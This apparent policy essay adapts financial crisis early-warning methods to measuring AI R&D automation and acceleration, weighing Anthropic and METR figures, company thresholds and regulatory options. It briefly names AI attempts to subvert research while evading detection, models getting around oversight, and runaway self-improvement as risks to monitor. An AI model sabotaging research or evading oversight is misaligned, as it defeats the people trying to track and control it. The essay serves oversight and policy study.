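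| Survey | 6. Staff estimates of their productivity gains | Subjective |
| Survey | 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Staff may understate it |
| Operational | 8. How researchers spend their time | Also shifts with company priorities |
| Operational | 9. Defects in work produced by AI | People disagree about what counts as a defect |
| Operational | 10. Attempts by AI to subvert real research | AI may evade detection |
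| Organizational | 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Also depends on funding and the job market |
| Organizational | 12. Division of computing power between activities | Companies may categorize activities differently |
| Organizational | 13. Computing's share of R&D spending | Also moves with computing prices and larger training runs |
| Organizational | 14. Actions AI may take without human approval | Practice may differ from the written rules |

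Most of these metrics describe automation or human oversight, and only metric 5 directly tracks the pace of AI progress. If a company needs half as much computing power as last year to reach the same score, its efficiency has doubled. Automated research could cause a large, sustained rise in the rate of such gains, but so could better data or larger training runs.

Many measures of AI acceleration record automation that has already happened, so by the time they look worrying there may be little time left to intervene. Test results can give earlier notice, because AI systems must be able to do research tasks before companies can hand those tasks over, but nobody knows how much earlier. By contrast, economists could use past crises to measure the lead time of the credit-to-GDP gap, and found that it worked best two to five years ahead.

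Headcount is also hard to use because the signals method requires deciding in advance whether a rise or a fall is the warning sign, and either change in the number of researchers could be one. Full automation would let a company employ fewer researchers, but until then AI may make each researcher more valuable and encourage hiring.

### Why one metric isn't enough

Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because each has weaknesses that others can offset. For example, if computing takes a growing share of R&D spending, AI agents may be replacing researchers, or the company may be training larger models. Data on how the company divides its computing power could distinguish these two explanations. Comparing the computing power used by the company's own AI agents with that used to serve customers would also help separate automation from ordinary business growth.

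Some measures are more alarming when they rise together than when only one does. For example, a company would have more reason to worry if it relied more on AI for major decisions while finding more defects in AI-produced work. Greenwood and colleagues found a similar pattern in finance, where credit growth was a much stronger warning of a crisis when asset prices were also booming.

Even a good combination of measures could miss a sudden change. If AI did nearly all the work of AI research but humans still had to choose the direction, progress might accelerate little because those humans would limit the pace. If AI later took over that task too, progress could speed up dramatically while the automation metrics barely moved.

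Companies would produce most of these figures, and might understate automation if they feared government intervention. They also consider some of the most useful figures commercially sensitive, such as how they divide their computing power. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect these confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals, and that outside organizations could check them.

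In January 2026, Toner and colleagues identified similar gaps, finding that existing benchmarks were insufficient for measuring or forecasting automation and that outsiders depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. They also warned that better data might not settle the main disagreement. People who expect rapid acceleration and people who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how AI research works, so they can interpret the same figures differently.

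### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) offered three kinds of measurement: how much AI R&D the company's AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

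Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind that estimate, which makes it practical to classify a large amount of work, but a new model might rate the same work differently. To keep the series consistent, the company would need to rate old and new work with the same model, or show how much the result changes when it switches models. Six months is also a very short history. A share of work can't easily be converted into a speed, because AI may also help with work that people lead, or lead projects that nobody would otherwise have started.

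The figures for code have a longer history. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Company leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. In October, Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* that a securities filing put the share of code contributions above 90 percent. Some of the increase since May could come from a broader definition. This indicator can now rise by less than 10 percentage points, however much faster research becomes.

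Tests of research ability have a similar problem. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that models score so well on the company's best task-based tests of automated R&D that the tests can no longer measure improvement. Another widely used measure is the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete. This length used to double about every seven months and has more recently doubled about every four. But METR, which runs the test, could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure.

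In March 2026, Anthropic also surveyed 130 of its research employees, whose median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found little value in a survey that Anthropic had used in its February Risk Report, citing the small sample, coarse questions and the way the company framed them. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent.

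### Eight times the code, 45 times the code

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's account of the filing. Yet the company judged in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

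The two code figures may not measure the same thing. The earlier one counts lines merged into the codebase, while the later one refers to code "contributed", which could be broader. *When AI builds itself* gives the earlier figure's baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another, although output per engineer was already climbing in 2025. Its chart counts code per person, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, notes that "person" here means anyone who contributed code in the previous 12 months. If salespeople start writing a little code with AI, they are counted too and can lower the average.

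The size of the jump is another reason to check. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Growth had slowed from 130 percent to about 40 percent a quarter, and a rise to 45 times the baseline would mean growth of more than 460 percent. Better models could have caused some of that rise. The second-quarter figure may also have been too low, because Anthropic appears to have published it about halfway through the quarter, which would make it what economists call a preliminary estimate. Kwa's extrapolation puts output above 10 times the baseline by the end of June.

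The August Risk Report covers February to July, so the fairer comparison is with the figure of 8. That figure is compatible with research less than twice as fast. Kwa starts from a standard economic model in which

increase in researcher output = (increase in code)^β

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If it was half, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or 2.8 times the output, since AI hasn't sped up the other half of the job in this model. Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rule proposed by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

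increase in overall progress = (increase in researcher output)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power held constant, 2.8 times the researcher output makes progress about 1.8 times as fast.

This result hardly depends on whether code can substitute for other research work, such as thinking of ideas. That happens to be true for numbers near 8, but the same equations give a much wider range for a 45-fold increase.

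| How easily code substitutes for other work | 8 times the code: researcher output | 8 times the code: overall progress | 45 times the code: researcher output | 45 times the code: overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (elasticity 0.5) | 2.7× | 1.7× | 3.7× | 2.0× |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 2.8× | 1.8× | 6.7× | 2.8× |
| Easily (elasticity 2) | 2.9× | 1.8× | 12.2× | 4.0× |

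The amount of code produced becomes a less informative indicator as it grows, which is when an official would most want to rely on it. Most of the extra code adds little if code is a poor substitute for ideas, but if it is a good substitute, researchers can gain a great deal by spending nearly all their time producing it.

All these estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, a range that allows for sampling error. Dividing the 8-fold increase by a middle value of 1.8 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, and overall progress under the basic model is then only 1.5 times as fast. Staff may also use AI to write tools that are barely worth having. Kwa still thinks coding agents alone have probably more than doubled researcher output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

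Estimates differ even more on how much researcher output would have to rise to double overall progress. Greenblatt's rule implies about 3.5 times, which in the basic model requires 12 times as much code. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests about 5 times. Anthropic has said that doubling progress would take an increase roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, which Redwood Research interprets as about 40 times. In the basic model, a 45-fold rise in code would be far above the first two thresholds but far below the third.

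### An outside estimate from test scores

METR used a more direct approach in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

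The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Financial modelers face a similar problem with the credit-to-GDP gap, whose trend is unreliable without at least ten years of data. METR had less than three years of data, with only one year after the apparent acceleration.

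A faster rise in the index also isn't necessarily caused by AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The figure applies mainly to tasks with clear answers, which are easier to score than open-ended research.

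METR took no payment from Anthropic, so its assessment is more independent than the company's own figures. But it was still hard to check because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic said was to avoid helping other AI developers. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks, which would make it expensive to repeat every month at every leading company.

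The published series compare as follows. "With automation" means that a measure moves as AI takes over work, which could happen before or after overall progress speeds up.

| Measure | Published history | Frequency | Reporter | Timing | Possible source of revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can complete | Covers models released since 2019 | When new models appear | METR | Early | New test tasks |
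| Code per engineer | Since 2021 | Quarterly figures, published irregularly | Anthropic | With automation | Partial quarters, changed definitions |
| Share of code written by Claude | Since early 2025 | Irregular | Anthropic | With automation | Better tracking of who wrote the code |
| Staff estimates of output | A few surveys | Irregular | Anthropic | With automation | Different questions |
| Share of R&D led by Claude | February to August 2026 | No long record yet | Anthropic | With automation | A new rating model |
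| Growth in benchmark scores | Since March 2024 | One outside assessment | METR, using Anthropic's data | Late | Choice of models and method |

Code per engineer covers more than 20 quarters, but it has the weakest connection to the speed of research. Task length has the longest history of the six measures, is reported by an outside organization, and is the most likely to give early warning. It would be the strongest candidate if METR could keep adding harder tasks while keeping new results comparable with earlier ones.

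### What thresholds do companies use?

According to Chan and colleagues, three leading companies included AI R&D in their safety frameworks as of March 2026. These documents describe how the companies will manage severe risks.

| Company and document | Threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (2026) | Compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Progress in 2018–2024 |
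| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025), "High" level | Like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | The same researchers in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (2025) | Ability to significantly accelerate AI development | No numerical baseline in Chan and colleagues' summary |

Only Anthropic's threshold specifies a rate of progress. OpenAI's threshold is based on how much a model helps researchers, so a company could cross it without progress accelerating much if computing power remained the bottleneck. Google DeepMind's threshold uses the word "significantly", so the company has to decide how much acceleration is enough.

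Anthropic's wording also leaves open which baseline to use and whether to count only the acceleration caused by AI, and either choice could change whether the threshold is met. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the test as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", while Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview referred to a sustained doubling attributable to AI. METR's estimate of 1.9 uses a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already helping to write code. If progress in those months was faster than in 2018–2024, the increase over the older baseline would be larger than 1.9. Counting only the part caused by AI would make the figure smaller.

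This uncertainty has already affected a decision. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the August Risk Report was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

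METR published that judgment on November 5, almost four months after the date it described. Anthropic expects to issue Risk Reports every three to six months. If progress is twice as fast as before, a four-month delay covers as much progress as eight months did at the old rate.

### What does the law require?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires each large developer of advanced AI to describe its approach to assessing and managing "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight (quoted in Chan et al., March 2026). This reporting duty covers AI systems that companies use for their own research, but it doesn't specify a measure of automation or a rate of progress to report.

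The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of the computing power used to train models, which many leading companies stopped publishing in 2024. This could help outsiders judge how much progress comes from larger training runs, but not how much research AI performs. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues found that the early transparency laws did not focus on indicators of AI R&D automation. A government that wanted companies to report such indicators regularly, using a common definition, would have to ask them to.

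## Which steps of the financial method break down for AI?

In the signals method, researchers date past crises, score each indicator against them, pick a threshold and test the result on new crises. Most of these steps need past examples of the event, and AI has at most one. The method was not designed for AI, so applying it to AI is inference rather than an established finding. Numbers in the worked examples are invented unless a source is given.

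### What would count as the event?

The definition of a currency crisis is a formula, so two economists with the same exchange rate and reserve figures will date one to the same month. AI acceleration has several competing definitions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at AI progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must plausibly be due to AI. Another candidate is recursive self-improvement, which Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, describes as a model building better versions of itself without human guidance. It isn't obvious where that begins, and Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish it from routine AI development.

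The choice of definition can change a signal's score. Suppose an indicator crossed its threshold in January 2026 and the signal window is 24 months.

| Definition of the event | Has it happened by early December 2026? | Score for the January signal |
|---|---|---|
| Progress doubles because of AI | Yes, Anthropic announced it on November 10 | Correct (A) |
| AI improves itself without human guidance | No, people still direct the research | Open until January 2028, then a false alarm (B) if nothing happens |

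Even the first event is hard to identify, because Anthropic's policy counts progress that the company expects as well as progress it has observed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock market filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A document dated one day earlier said that the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is going. But an economist filling in the four-outcome table still has to decide whether November 2026 was an event. If the expected models disappoint, the event may have to be removed, as might a banking crisis that economists recorded in the month a central bank began to expect it.

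The date is also disputed. METR's review leaves open a date as early as mid-July. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, wrote on November 6 that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. A signal on March 1 would have come about four and a half months before mid-July and more than eight months before November 10, so an official who needs six months' notice would have had enough time only if the November date is correct.

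The baseline can matter just as much. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), compares the company's pace with a year earlier, which adds a third baseline to METR's and Anthropic's. Suppose progress ran at a rate of 1.0 before AI helped, 1.2 in 2024–25 and 2.2 now. Progress is then 2.2 times as fast as before AI helped but only about 1.8 times as fast as in 2024–25, so it has crossed a threshold of 2 when measured from the first baseline but not from the second.

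### Scoring an indicator without past events

Runaway acceleration, the event that worries officials most, has never happened, so an indicator's hit rate for it is 0/0, which is undefined. The noise-to-signal ratio divides by the hit rate, so it is undefined at every threshold, and no threshold can be chosen for having the lowest ratio. The remedies that economists developed for the ratio's faults don't help, because the BIS rule requires an indicator to have signaled two thirds of past crises, the usefulness formula needs a miss rate, and the ROC curve plots hit rates. The odds formula, which turns a base rate and a noise-to-signal ratio into the chance of a crisis, lacks both inputs.

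Only the false alarm rate can still be estimated. Suppose an indicator has given no alarms in 36 calm months. If its false alarm rate is f and the months are independent, the chance of this is (1 − f)³⁶, which is about 5 percent when f is 8 percent. An economist can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 8 percent a month. That isn't very reassuring, because a rate of 8 percent would mean about one false alarm a year. Getting the limit below 1 percent would take almost 25 years without an alarm.

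In practice the limit would be weaker, because an indicator's reading this month is usually close to last month's. Three years of slow-moving data may contain only a few independent observations.

| Independent observations in 36 silent months | False alarm rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 36 | 8% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 3 | 63% |

Estimating the false alarm rate also requires establishing that the months were calm, meaning that no event followed within 24 months. If Anthropic's announcement counts as an event, any signal in the 24 months before it was correct. That period begins in November 2024, and METR's comparison of benchmark growth begins in March 2024, which leaves eight calm months. Even if those months were independent and none produced a signal, they would only show with 95 percent confidence that the false alarm rate is below about 31 percent.

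A low false alarm rate also proves little on its own, because an indicator that can never signal has a false alarm rate of zero. If 1 percent of months were pre-event months, even an indicator with a hit rate of 100 percent and a false alarm rate of 8 percent would be right in only 11 percent of the months in which it signaled.

If we accept Anthropic's announcement as a real event, we can calculate a hit rate, but from only one case. Almost any measure that rose during 2025 and 2026 would count as having predicted it, including the share of code written by AI and the price of memory chips. Some measures are also part of the evidence for the event they are supposed to predict. Growth in benchmark scores, for example, is much of the public evidence that progress has doubled, so it can't also count as an independent warning of the doubling.

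### Could earlier jumps in capability stand in?

An economist could get more events by using smaller ones that resemble the event of interest. For example, they could date past jumps in AI capability and check which indicators moved first. This would at least show whether an indicator has moved before any of these jumps, and by how long.

The most obvious candidate is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organizations in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyzes the size of its lead over earlier models but gives two reasons for doubt. Anthropic may have trained the model with more computing power than the trend predicts, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. The company may also tune its models to its own benchmarks, which would make the jump look larger than it was.

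Another candidate is the faster growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. According to *METR Time Horizons*, this length grew about threefold a year before 2024 and was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026. It predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. If so, at least part of the acceleration came from companies shifting their spending toward reinforcement learning. An indicator that predicted this acceleration well might therefore be tracking training budgets, and might not predict an acceleration caused by automated research.

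In finance, an indicator can transfer badly from one kind of event to another. Fast import growth, for example, was a weak warning of currency crises but a mildly reassuring sign for banking crises. A large training run and a self-sustaining research loop have far less in common than those two kinds of crisis, so indicators may transfer even less well between them.

There would also be few proxy events. If there were only three jumps and an indicator gave a warning before each one, its true hit rate could still be as low as 37 percent, because an indicator with that hit rate would catch all three about one time in 20.

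Research tasks may offer better proxies, because AI has to master them before it can automate research. Toner and colleagues arrange them as a ladder: software engineering, then conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas, and finally setting strategy. The time AI takes to climb from one rung to the next would be some evidence of when it will reach the top. But in January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and they warned that useful data on those might appear only shortly before full automation.

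### Thresholds for a series that keeps rising

Kaminsky's model issues a signal when a reading is among the most extreme tenth in a country's own history. This rule works for foreign reserves, which rise and fall, but fails for a series that grows steadily, because every new reading is a record and so falls in the top tenth. The indicator then signals every month, so its hit rate and false alarm rate are both 100 percent and its noise-to-signal ratio is 1, the value for an indicator with no information.

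Many AI measures are like this. Anthropic's code per engineer set a new record in each of the most recent quarters it published, and the company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Economists avoid the problem by using yearly changes for most indicators and comparing credit with a slow-moving trend. The obvious remedy for AI is to do the same, by comparing this month's growth with its average over the past 12 months.

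That has the opposite fault. Suppose a series grows by 0.1 a month on a logarithmic scale, which is about 3.3-fold a year, and the rate suddenly jumps to 0.2, or about 11-fold a year. (This is close to the change in METR's task lengths.) If the average includes the current month, then m months after the jump

gap = 0.1 × (12 − m)/12

| Months of faster growth | Monthly growth | 12-month average | Gap |
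|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.108 | 0.092 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.025 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0 |

With a threshold just below 0.05, the alarm would stop after six months. By the end of the year the gap would be zero, although the series was still growing twice as fast as before and had reached 3.3 times the level it would have had at the old rate.

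A gradual acceleration might not set off the alarm. If monthly growth rises by 0.005 each month, it takes 20 months to double from 0.1 to 0.2. The average lags by five and a half months' worth of increases, so the gap between current growth and the average never exceeds 0.0275. This is a problem because an acceleration driven by automation could well be gradual, as AI takes over one research task after another.

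A fixed baseline solves the fading problem. If growth is always compared with the old rate of 0.1, the gap stays at 0.1 for as long as growth stays at 0.2. But once the alarm is on, it stays on, and it can't distinguish a pace that has doubled and settled from one that is still climbing. A fixed baseline also depends on getting the old rate right. When METR revised its test in early 2026 by adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, its estimates of the rate of progress rose a lot. A threshold based on the old test would have needed recalculating for the new one.

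This is the easiest of the faults so far to repair. An analyst could use a fixed baseline, publish the old and new versions of the series side by side, and add a higher threshold for further acceleration. But nobody can check the choice of threshold against past events, and that check was the main advantage of the financial method over picking a number that seems alarming.

### A few companies instead of dozens of countries

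| | Financial studies | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases compared | 23 countries (Berg and Pattillo), 42 (Greenwood and colleagues) | A handful of leading companies |
| Period | 1970–95 and 1950–2016 | Benchmark growth since March 2024, task length for models since 2019 |
| Past events | Up to 70 currency crises, 50 banking crises | No runaway acceleration, and at most one announced doubling |
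| What the cases share | Global interest rates, trade, foreign lenders | Research methods, chips, benchmarks and often staff who have moved between them |

The last row matters because cases that move together add little information. If the correlation between every pair of cases is ρ, then n cases are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones when estimating an average. With a correlation of 0.8, five AI companies are worth about 1.2. Adding more companies of the same kind would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.25. Countries aren't independent either. With a correlation of 0.3, 23 countries would be worth about three. But financial studies can also add decades, and a crisis in 1982 and another in 1997 are much less alike than two AI companies in the same year.

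The growth of companies' combined revenue can speed up even when no single company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Over the period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The total sped up largely because the faster-growing company became a bigger part of it. For example, if one company has revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has revenue of 1 and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep up its rate once it makes up most of the total. If it can, the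 acceleration in the total will be real.

Outsiders also see only part of the sample. Anyone building a financial model can download credit and GDP figures for most countries, but AI companies hold the most informative data on AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. In his view, the company's unreleased models rule that out. Toner and colleagues think an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few outward signs until the resulting systems were in use.

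### How long is 24 months in AI?

The usual 24-month signal window is very long relative to the pace of AI progress. If the length of tasks AI can complete grows tenfold a year, models that can manage one-hour tasks when a signal is issued will manage hundred-hour tasks by the time the window closes. Cotra calculates that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which is at most half the length of the window.

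Quarterly data would have been too slow to track the events of 2026. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In late September, according to Mowshowitz, the company put the speedup at no less than 1.5. In early November it wrote in its share prospectus that it might "imminently" meet the doubling threshold, and on November 10 it said it had. A quarterly indicator would have produced one or perhaps two new readings in that time. Chan and Huamani report that on September 12, about two months before the November 10 announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

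AI data can be available quickly, because a company's computers record each piece of code and each experiment as it happens, whereas a statistical office needs weeks to estimate GDP. Most of the delay in AI data comes from interpreting the figures and deciding what to publish. Bot Mutiny dates METR's work at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and the company's own position was changing during those weeks.

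A shorter window would suit AI better but would lower precision. If an event happens once every 20 years, 10 percent of months fall within a 24-month window before an event, while 2.5 percent fall within a six-month window. By the odds formula, 24 percent of the signals from an indicator with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.35 would be correct with the long window, and 7 percent with the short one. A short window also leaves governments less time to act. Chan and colleagues point out that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and that faster AI progress may not make them any quicker.

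### Can causal models and expert forecasts replace a record?

Supporters of AI warnings can reasonably argue that estimating the probability of danger doesn't require a record of past cases. Engineers can estimate when a bridge will fail without having seen that design collapse, because they understand the forces involved. Similarly, if researchers know how AI research produces progress, they could calculate the danger from a causal model and ask experts to judge what the model leaves out.

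Cotra's post contains such a model, in which AI capability is the product of training compute and better methods, so their growth rates add up. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. They must improve three times as fast if methods and compute used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if methods contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and causes of the speedup.

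Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally,

speed of finding methods = √(labor × experimental compute)

If compute is held constant, researchers' labor must rise by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of 2 to 3. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work.

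The model is useful because people can check its prediction. It implies that if AI has doubled progress, researchers should be working about ten times as fast, and Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. These reports are weak support. METR criticized Anthropic's earlier staff survey partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

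Other models produce very different estimates. In the earlier comparison, the increase in researcher output needed to double progress ranges from about 3.5 times to perhaps 40. An official who saw a tenfold increase would conclude that progress had more than doubled under the lowest estimate, just doubled under Cotra's, and come nowhere near doubling under the highest. Some of the gap may arise because people define researcher output differently. Redwood Research defines a fourfold speedup as AI help worth as much as having all technical staff do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking, which is much more demanding than writing four times as much code.

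The disagreement about what happens next is wider still. Toner and her co-authors found that experts at their workshop were working from different pictures of automation:

| Model | What limits progress | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Nothing for long, because faster progress soon removes each bottleneck | Productivity rises 10-fold, then 100-fold, then 1,000-fold |
| Fizzle | Research yields too little to keep the loop going | AI does more of the research, but capabilities level off |
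| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI can't do | A manageable pace, with people closely involved |
| Expanding pie | New kinds of work that only people can do | Possibly rapid progress, with people still central |

Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, if AI does 90 percent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes only ten times as fast. Early on, all four models predict that AI will do a growing share of the research. If they make that equally likely, observing it shouldn't change anyone's view of which model is right. The workshop also found that people who expected slow progress and people who expected fast progress could both explain away awkward results. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those expecting slow progress could see a basic limit on intelligence, while those expecting fast progress could blame poor software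 tools. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the field doesn't yet have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

Expert forecasts had an early test in 2026. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times, well above that range. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, and puts the result several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. This suggests some of the best-informed forecasters were too cautious. However, it is only one episode, and METR's estimate is uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, 1.1, even Greenblatt's forecast would have been slightly too high.

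Forecasters can build a track record by answering many short-term questions, and METR has run a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. But forecasters who are good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may not be good at predicting whether runaway progress will occur, for the same reason that proxy events may mislead.

Causal models in particular call for caution. Sachs, Tornell and Velasco's model of financial crises fitted those of 1994–95 well but was nearly useless for 1997, and economists discovered this only because more crises occurred.

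A causal model can still show which claims about AI progress are consistent with each other and which measurements would distinguish rival theories. It can also supply a probability to compare with a cutoff fixed in advance, but people may disagree about that probability. If the cutoff is 20 percent, someone who gives the explosion model a 50 percent chance would raise the alarm and someone who gives it 10 percent would not, even if they agreed on every measurement.

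## Should an AI warning be a single trigger, a dashboard or both?

People who disagree about how likely runaway acceleration is could still agree in advance on what to do when a measurement reaches a certain level. Financial regulators have tied decisions to measurements by following a formula, by having experts judge a set of indicators, or by starting from a formula and explaining any departure from it. For AI, the best choice depends mainly on how disruptive the response would be. A weak alarm can automatically trigger reporting requirements and audits, which disrupt little, but it shouldn't automatically trigger a long pause in AI research.

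### A number with a fixed consequence

The most specific proposal for AI is in an essay on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. It calls for a halt once AI models can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months. METR's test would supply the measurement, and an independent body would do the evaluation.

The essay responds to OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. A model would reach it by working as a superhuman research scientist, or by letting OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. The essay objects that the threshold can't be measured because OpenAI doesn't define a generation or say how many months count as "several".

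The best argument for a fixed trigger is that people choose it before they know whom it will hurt. Bank regulators find it hardest to act during a boom, when everyone is making money, and an AI company would feel the same pressure not to act when its research was going unusually well. A fixed trigger also saves the weeks a board would spend deliberating.

The closest financial precedent is the Basel formula for the countercyclical buffer. If regulators had followed it mechanically, the buffer would have stayed at its maximum in early 2009, when British banks needed that capital to absorb losses.

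The two-month trigger has a different weakness. Two months is roughly 330 working hours, but in April 2026 METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours. Models will reach 330 hours around August 2027 if task length keeps growing tenfold a year, or in late 2028 if it goes back to doubling every seven months. METR would first have to create much longer tasks, and its choice of tasks would affect the date of the halt. The trigger also measures capability rather than acceleration, so even steady progress would eventually set it off.

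A limit on the pace of progress would avoid that last problem. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period. GovAI (2026), the research organization where Chan works, calls this a "speed limit on capabilities growth" in a summary with the same title. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

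A speed limit would restrain an acceleration directly, without anyone having to predict where it leads. But enforcing the limit would require a reliable measure of pace. Suppose the limit were twice the pace of 2024–25. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method, so the company and its regulator could each cite an estimate that supported its position. Chan, Winter and their co-authors give no number for the limit and leave a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work.

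### Indicators that experts interpret

Most of the same paper's proposals would feed a dashboard. Companies would report how much of their research is produced by AI and how quickly their algorithms become more efficient. They would also report how they divide R&D spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI systems that do research. Those figures would help show whether a shortage of computing power was likely to slow progress. Governments could also place independent auditors inside the companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues compare this with the work of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator.

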